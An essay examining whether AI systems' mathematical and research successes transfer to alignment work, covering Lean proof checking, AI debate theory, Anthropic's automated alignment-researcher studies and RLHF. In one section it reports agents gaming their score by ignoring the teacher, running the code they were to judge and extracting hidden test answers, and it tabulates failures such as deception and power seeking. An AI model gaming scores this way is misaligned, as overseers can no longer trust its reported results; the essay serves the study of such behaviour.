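FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of unpublished, research-level problems whose writers know the answers. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them in autumn 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 98% on a corrected version of the set. That leaves almost no room to measure further progress, so the harder tests now use problems that nobody has solved.

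In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, but these attempts cost over $220,000 in total. By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

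Many of those solutions came from OpenAI, which released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, or roughly one family for every eleven problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and has revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI did not publish its prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until others can replicate it.

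AI has also made progress on the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 10 November, five physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof of the first half of another, which concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). Ten days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This 1859 conjecture, which bears on how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, was the best-known open problem in mathematics.

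### What a proof checker verifies

Most of these results depend on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones and a few standard axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so if a bug makes one version accept a false proof, the others will probably reject it (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

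Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The Lean version in the post looks right, but it allows 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it is false. Lean accepts the statement anyway, though it would reject any attempted proof.

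Researchers would soon notice that mistake because it makes the theorem impossible to prove. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone defines an honest AI as one that gives the answers a careful person would give after seeing the evidence. Lean could then verify a proof that some training method produces honest AI, even though the human simulator from the vault problem meets the definition.

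Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and put it in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to read his 17 million lines of code to know what they prove. For some other results, the Lean code doesn't match the paper. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 of its October results, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes differs from the argument in the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

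### Four steps in theoretical alignment work

Proving a theorem is only one step in alignment theory. Someone also has to choose which part of the real problem to model, define it precisely, and judge whether the theorem is relevant to real systems.

| Step | Example: two AI systems debate before a judge | What a proof checker covers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to model | treat supervision as a game between two strong players and a weak judge | nothing |
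| Define it | fix the rules, the players' powers and what counts as winning | whether the definitions are well formed |
| Prove something | the honest player wins if both play perfectly | everything |
| Judge whether it applies | decide whether trained models and real people resemble the players and the judge | nothing |

An AI may be able to do steps that a proof checker can't. For the Erdős benchmark, an AI system translated 18 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom reviewed the translations. But Lean gives developers reliable feedback only on proofs, so practising with it trains a model most directly in the third step. In mathematics, other people have usually done the first two steps. Mathlib has a vetted statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, but alignment researchers have no agreed formal definition of honesty or manipulation.

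### How the theory of debate advanced

In their 2018 proposal for AI debate, Irving and colleagues modelled the human judge as a computer with little computing power and the debaters as having unlimited computing power. The judge works in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

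The proof turns the question into a game. Any question in PSPACE can take the form "Is there an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃, and so on, that makes this formula true?", where each *x* is 0 or 1. The debater who answers yes chooses the values that follow "there is", and the opponent chooses the values that follow "for every". The debater with the correct answer can always win, whatever values the other chooses. The judge only has to put the chosen values into the formula, which with 100 variables means checking one combination out of about 10³⁰.

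By contrast, a judge who hears from a single untrusted adviser can settle only questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

The main novelty was the idea that a game like this might describe how people could supervise AI. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, had long known that such games capture PSPACE. In 1997, Feige and Kilian had also modelled rival provers arguing before a judge, according to the history in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

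The theorem is correct, but real debaters don't have unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes, who had been testing debate with human debaters and judges, described a problem called "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many difficult parts that the opponent knows one of them is false but can't find it.

For example, suppose *N* is the product of two 300-digit primes, and debater A claims that *N* itself is prime. Debater B can run a fast test that shows it isn't. But A splits the claim into ten parts: *N* has no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on up to the square root of *N*. Exactly one part is false, and finding it means finding the factor, for which nobody has published a fast method on ordinary computers. If B guesses, it has a one in ten chance of challenging the false part, and A then splits that range into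 ten more. The chance that B guesses right in all of 20 rounds is 1 in 10²⁰. Here the judge could run the fast test too, but in a real debate B's knowledge may come from something the judge can't check.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a prover splits the claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability. The prover then has to pick one estimate and claim that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, it could give each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being true, and the prover would, roughly, have to bet against those odds. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is and bets that a part is true, it wins 10 cents nine times out of ten and loses 90 cents the tenth time, so it breaks even on average.

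The new protocol also needed a new definition, which calls an argument "stable" if its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument that needs 1,000 independent claims to be true is unstable, because if each claim is 99.9% likely instead of certain, the chance that they are all true is only about 37%. An honest prover may be unable to win with a correct argument if it is unstable. But an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

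| Year | Change to the model or definitions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | supervision becomes a game between players with unlimited computing power | a proof that a weak judge can settle any question in PSPACE |
| 2020 | the debaters have limited computing power | examples in which the honest debater loses |
| 2025 | the debaters get different jobs, and arguments must be stable | a proof that an honest estimator can defeat false arguments |

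In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* built on the definition of stability by studying it as "fractional block sensitivity", an equivalent measure that complexity theorists already used for how easily changes to the inputs can flip an answer. An AI mathematician should be able to speed up this kind of work, because the definition already existed and what remained was to connect it to the known measure and prove some results.

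The earlier advances are less encouraging. An AI mathematician given only the 2018 definitions could have proved the PSPACE theorem, but the proof would not have revealed that the protocol fails when the debaters have limited computing power.

### Would cheap proofs lead to better definitions?

Someone could have asked that AI mathematician whether the honest debater still wins with limited computing power. The example with prime numbers is simple enough that a strong system might have found it within hours. More generally, researchers could ask an AI to drop a theorem's assumptions one at a time and look for cases where the conclusion fails. They could then test definitions the way machine learning researchers test training methods, and discard most of them quickly.

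Until recently, proofs took too much work for that. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the software. He also describes working on a proof for hours before realising that the statement was false. He expects language models to automate much of this labour. At the $300 per attempt that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed, trying a theorem with 20 different definitions would cost $6,000. Most attempts at that price failed on the Erdős conjectures, but checking a new definition for obvious flaws should usually be far easier than solving a problem that has been open for decades.

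The answer to one Erdős problem depends on how the "density" of a set is defined. Density is the share of whole numbers that belong to the set. For some sets this share never settles as one counts higher, so mathematicians have to choose between the largest value it keeps approaching, the smallest such value, and a definition that applies only if the share does settle. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, while the third case remains open. Because the proofs took little effort, a single project could reveal this difference. Mathematicians can be interested in all three definitions, but alignment researchers have to decide which one fits the AI system they are worried about.

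People supplied the questions behind nearly all of AI's mathematical successes. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. The proof that the physicists accepted in November built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official version of the problem, told Mint that he knows of no comparable starting point for the problem's second half. In the work on the Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*).

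However, proving a hard theorem also involves posing problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them. A proof of 17 million lines contains a great many lemmas, and Alpöge can't have thought of them all, so Claude must have done more than fill in steps that a person had laid out.

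The more important difference is that a finished proof can confirm that a lemma was a good choice, but not that a definition in alignment theory was. A lemma is good if it helps to prove the theorem, whereas the definition has to fit something outside the mathematics.

Proofs sometimes provide evidence about definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The post argues that the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system could prove it. This works because mathematicians already believed the theorem, and a wrong definition would probably have made it false. Nobody has a trusted theorem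 about aligned superintelligence that could play this role. Researchers do have simpler test cases. For example, a good definition of manipulation should cover a confidence trick and exclude a doctor's honest advice. An AI could test a proposed definition on thousands of such cases, but somebody would still need to know the right answers.

A valid proof may also be too complicated to learn from. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Rubinstein's 265-page readable account still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses, although his own computer checks of the Lean code had found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians can take months to work out the ideas without harm, but alignment researchers would often want to know why a theorem is true, because they expect some of its assumptions to fail in practice. A reader of the 2018 proof, for example,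 can see that the winning debater needs a perfect reply to every move, and can ask what happens without one.

### Has AI solved an open problem in alignment theory?

The best evidence that AI progress in mathematics carries over to alignment theory would be an AI system solving an alignment theory problem, with an expert vouching for the result. There seems to be no public case of this in agent foundations, or for problems from the Alignment Research Center or the Alignment Project, through which the UK AI Security Institute funds outside research.

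The mathematical results closest to alignment theory are in complexity theory, the branch that includes the theorems about debate. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced in August 2026, includes results on quantum complexity and on the computational resources that arithmetic calculations require. OpenAI's October manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Mathematicians had not confirmed the proof when International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Later that month, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any algorithm for a certain problem must be. An AI that can do this could probably also prove many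 theorems about debate, provided that someone had stated them precisely.

The lack of direct successes is only weak evidence against transfer. AI companies may not have tried their models on open problems in alignment theory, or may not have published the attempts. Many of these problems are also unsuitable for such a test because nobody has stated them precisely enough. The Erdős benchmark accepted only conjectures that could be stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Aaronson and his student ran into this obstacle with Christiano's question about neural networks.

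If an AI proved a theorem that alignment researchers had already stated, the result would be useful to them but would mostly confirm an ability that the Riemann proof has already shown. It would be more informative if an AI examined a current protocol and found an assumption that matters in practice before anyone had asked about it, as Barnes did for debate in 2020.

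## How have AI systems done when set to alignment research?

AI has made more visible progress in empirical alignment research than in alignment theory. In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents found better training methods than human researchers did. In both, people had defined success in advance and given the agents a score to raise.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, returned to the experiment that OpenAI's superalignment team had begun with, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Leike, who had proposed the automated alignment researcher in 2022, took part in the study. The researchers asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model as well as possible using only a weak model's labels. The strong model had to judge which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The score was again how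 much of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels had been closed, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and combines this with the strong model's initial predictions. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks answer B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The odds in favour of A fall from 4:1 to about 2.7:1, which is a 73% chance. The method trains the strong model on these corrected probabilities, then uses the model's new predictions to correct the probabilities again.

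*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on other tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues used Anthropic's own training system to train a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the method that corrects the teacher's labels, the result improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. They had tried only one simple way of asking for the model's own opinion, and they suspect it was not a good one. But they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data.

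The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents also worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but some of the shortcuts also worked on a different kind of test data, so a second test would not have exposed those.

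The agents found loopholes in the experiment that its designers had missed. This takes some of the adversarial thinking that alignment research needs, but the agents didn't apply it to the problem they were supposed to solve.

The human score of 0.23 is a weak baseline because it comes from one week of tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new methods and submit results as often as they liked. The agents' success in mathematics makes it unlikely that they were just lucky, but nobody knows what two people could have achieved in 800 hours.

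### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied a similar approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour. A team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train each one out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the five then repeatedly chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. They continued until the scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code for violations.

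For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark. For example, raising a model's honesty score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. They then combined the results from three to five benchmarks for each failure using the geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. If a method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so agents can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

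Chen and colleagues found improvements on all ten failures, though the size varied widely.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method | Methods tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% | 44 |
| Deception | says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 163 |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 151 |
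| Jailbreaks | complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 170 |
| Privacy violation | reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 209 |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 162 |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 200 |
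| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy | gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% | 221 |

To test whether the models had really changed, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. They then took the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where it still helped. It also reduced misbehaviour in almost all the audits they ran with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. The audits are the least biased of these tests, because nobody used their results to choose a method. When agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so it was important to use several different benchmarks.

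Chen and colleagues rejected any method that badly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss substantial losses. It tested general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. They rejected a method only if the resulting model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions and a model that gets 70% right, each interval extends more than 6 points either way, so the model could lose about 12 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They acknowledge that the check can only rule out a collapse. Some of the methods may therefore have made models safer partly by making them less useful.

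### Did the agents beat human researchers?

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had all worked on AI safety for at least a year and published on at least one of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested with three training runs. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

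Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after every attempt, while the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing the results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. With another attempt, a researcher whose idea damaged the model too much might have fixed it by training for less time or adding ordinary examples.

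The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. If 150 methods each truly closed 50% of the gap, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would typically be about 63%. The hidden benchmarks and audits make it very unlikely that the agents' improvements were only luck, but those tests compare their methods with the untrained model, so they don't show how large the advantage over human ideas is. Researchers at the leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might also have had stronger ideas.

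Chen and colleagues next gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from. These did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving each of five agents in a team a different human idea did not help either. In the weak supervision study, by contrast, the agents did much better when people gave each one a different starting direction, even a vague one. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas.

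Human ideas may still matter despite the later result, because all the agents could read human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, which trains a model on its own answers after removing the sycophantic ones. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a single run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. The agents were good at choosing, adjusting and combining known methods, as in the *Claudini* study of attacks on language models. This skill is valuable, but capabilities researchers who improve training methods need it too.

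The agents cheated less successfully than in the earlier study. Chen and colleagues identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 produced a winning method. In most of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases, so the count could miss cheating that Claude doesn't recognise.

In an experiment closer to a laboratory's real work, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This gives reason to hope that a weaker AI could help align a stronger one. However, the early version had already received some alignment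 training, and Sonnet was trying to raise the score on the same audit. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures, not alignment as a whole.

### What people did for the agents

People chose the ten failures and decided how to measure them before any agent began work. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand before accepting a benchmark. They also made sure the models had room to improve and that a low score did not simply reflect a lack of ability. In the weak supervision study, people supplied the analogy between a weak model and a human supervisor, and removed data patterns that would have made the task too easy.

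These were the steps that might take a different skill in alignment in the earlier comparison between a lie detector and a data filter. The agents did the steps that both kinds of research share, including writing code, training models and deciding what to try after a disappointing score. Their success is good evidence that ordinary research skill is enough for an alignment task once someone has found a suitable measure, but it does little to settle whether finding the measure takes something more.

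The agents closed 82% of the gap on deception benchmarks, which pressure a model to say something it knows to be false. Someone still has to judge whether a model that resists this pressure would also be honest when it had its own reasons to lie. Chen and colleagues accept that all their benchmarks are only proxies for misalignment in real use. They point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers could make far fewer attempts than with half-hour training runs. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

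Anthropic suggests that an AI might make up for its lack of research taste by trying a large number of ideas. This is plausible when a program can score every idea. Judging 150 results by hand, at two hours each, would take a person 300 hours, and the judgements might still be wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore expect designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. They also hope that better methods for learning from weak supervision would help people train agents on work that is harder to check. But Anthropic stresses that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the results don't mean current models are "general-purpose alignment scientists".

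### The same model without a score

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that beat the 28 researchers' ideas, did badly on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the model questions from two papers that were not yet public. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed its work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

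One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their colleagues, was whether people can break a model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because a persona can affect whether a model exploits flaws in its objective. The other question, which was not about alignment, was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate.

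For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and an additional computing budget. Both agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although people had to fix one fault in the software that ran the agents. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1.

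The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers' early ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and argued that no such signal could. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

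At least in these cases, the agents lacked the skill to use the criticism they received, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain their failures. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning their experiments.

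The criticism, though, listed serious faults alongside many trivial ones. One lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues also list an experiment in which agents beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. Together with the other results, it allows a rough comparison of how agents perform at alignment research and at general AI research.

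| | Alignment or safety question | Other AI research question |
|---|---|---|
| A score to raise | agents beat the human baselines in both Anthropic studies | agents beat the human baseline for fast training |
| Open-ended | paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 | paper on tables scored 1 out of 6 |

The agents' success depended on whether a question came with a score, and there is no sign that it mattered whether the question was about alignment. This is evidence against a skill that only alignment research needs. It fits better with the view that both fields need the same skills, but alignment relies more on the ones AI is bad at because fewer of its questions come with a score.

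The evidence is thin because there was only one paper in each of the open-ended cases. The standards also differed. The agents in the Anthropic studies had to raise a score, while the agents in the open-ended cases had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and had days to do what had taken the original researchers months. The question about personas was open-ended, but experiments could answer it. None of these trials tested conceptual alignment research, such as arguing that a new way of supervising AI would be safe.

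The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run out of control. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and published the reviews so that others can judge them. They disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or simply got stuck on their first approach. When they repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the problems recurred, though this agent did find realistic data. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited its AI research abilities. They plan to test newer models on more papers, and the results could change quickly.

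AI systems have improved quickly at the related task of reproducing published research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they could reproduce about 20% of the results in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024, and fifteen months later they had reached the top of its scale. However, the test gives them the code and data for a study that someone else has already designed.

### What the laboratories report

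OpenAI claims to have an AI that does a more limited job than the one Kirgis and colleagues set. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

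High-level planning is a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents write, and people still set the research priorities. The company's success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is sensible for measuring reliability, but it probably removes many of the tasks on which alignment research would differ most from other AI research. OpenAI states that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher, but it doesn't report separately how well its agents do at alignment and capabilities work. It divides their activity into phases, such as designing, building and analysing, and combines the two in every phase.

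Press accounts of Anthropic's R&D Automation Index also give a single figure for all AI research and development, the 26% of work that Claude led in August. The index rates work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Work that Claude leads is at AL4. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work.

Anthropic reports separately how much computing power goes to safety. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that was "AI-driven". If the total includes the AI-driven part, then the AI-driven share of computing power was about twice as high for safety work as for other work, whatever the overall AI-driven share. For example, if 25 of every 100 units were AI-driven, safety would account for 3 of those 25 units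 and 3 of the other 75, so half of its computing power would be AI-driven, compared with 22 of 94 units, or 23%, for other work.

This is some evidence that Anthropic finds AI useful for safety work, but it doesn't show that AI is good at the difficult parts. Running thousands of automated audits takes a lot of computing power and little judgement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warning that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. It is also unclear how much of the work was alignment research, since Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same 6% to 12% as going to "safety monitoring".

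Outsiders have little other evidence to go on. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. OpenAI could provide a much better comparison by labelling each task it records as alignment or capabilities research. It already records how long each task would take a person, whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone had to help, so it could then check whether agents need more help with alignment tasks than with capabilities tasks of the same length.

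## Does understanding a model well enough to align it also show how to make it more capable?

We could label tasks as alignment or capabilities research to see which kind AI does better, but the results of those tasks are harder to label because one discovery can be useful for both. If most discoveries about how models work are useful for both, alignment research by either humans or AI will speed up capabilities research.

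Suppose researchers suspect that a model follows instructions only when it classifies its situation as a test. To correct this, they may have to find out how it recognises tests, represents its goals, and maintains a plan while doing something else. Understanding how it maintains a plan would also help them see why it loses the plan during long tasks. According to this argument, a model pursues its goals with the same mechanisms that make it capable, so researchers cannot learn enough to change its goals without also learning what limits its abilities.

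*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post that collects several researchers' views, argues that understanding a system better makes it easier to improve, as advances in biology led to better medicine. It also suggests that an interpretability tool's potential to advance capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment.

Even when alignment and capability depend on the same mechanisms in a model, understanding those mechanisms leads to a more capable model only if that knowledge concerns something that limits performance, someone thinks of a remedy, and the remedy still works in large models.

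### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most famous case began as alignment research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts those choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

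If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is about 73%. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He expected the method to have serious problems, and wanted a working version so that people would start fixing them.

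Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned out to be commercially valuable. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human demonstrations and RLHF to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* calls RLHF the most prominent example of alignment work that also improved capabilities.

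People disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. One critic of Christiano's post considered RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and made it accessible to many more people. He expected that training on good examples of dialogue, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

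Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a rough comparison between training on answers that people had rated highly (text-davinci-002) and RLHF (text-davinci-003). Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference, though the two models may also have differed in their other training data. The critic responded with the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which apparently had not been trained with RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. Another commenter blamed Sydney's behavior on poor training, because it repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not.

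Christiano guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano calls his numbers wild guesses, and nobody has data that could settle the question.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that most of science works by making things happen sooner, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

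RLHF shows that a method for making models do what people want can also make them much more useful. But it only weakly supports the argument that understanding a model well enough to align it also shows how to make it more capable, because developers can use RLHF without knowing how the model works internally. They only need to be able to adjust the model to raise its score.

### Induction heads and a rival to attention

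Research on induction heads is a better test, since it began with an attempt to understand a mechanism. Most language models are transformers, which use "attention" to draw information from all earlier tokens (words or parts of words). An induction head is a part of the attention mechanism that continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada", the head retrieves what followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. It also works on sequences of random tokens, so it can't depend only on memorised phrases.

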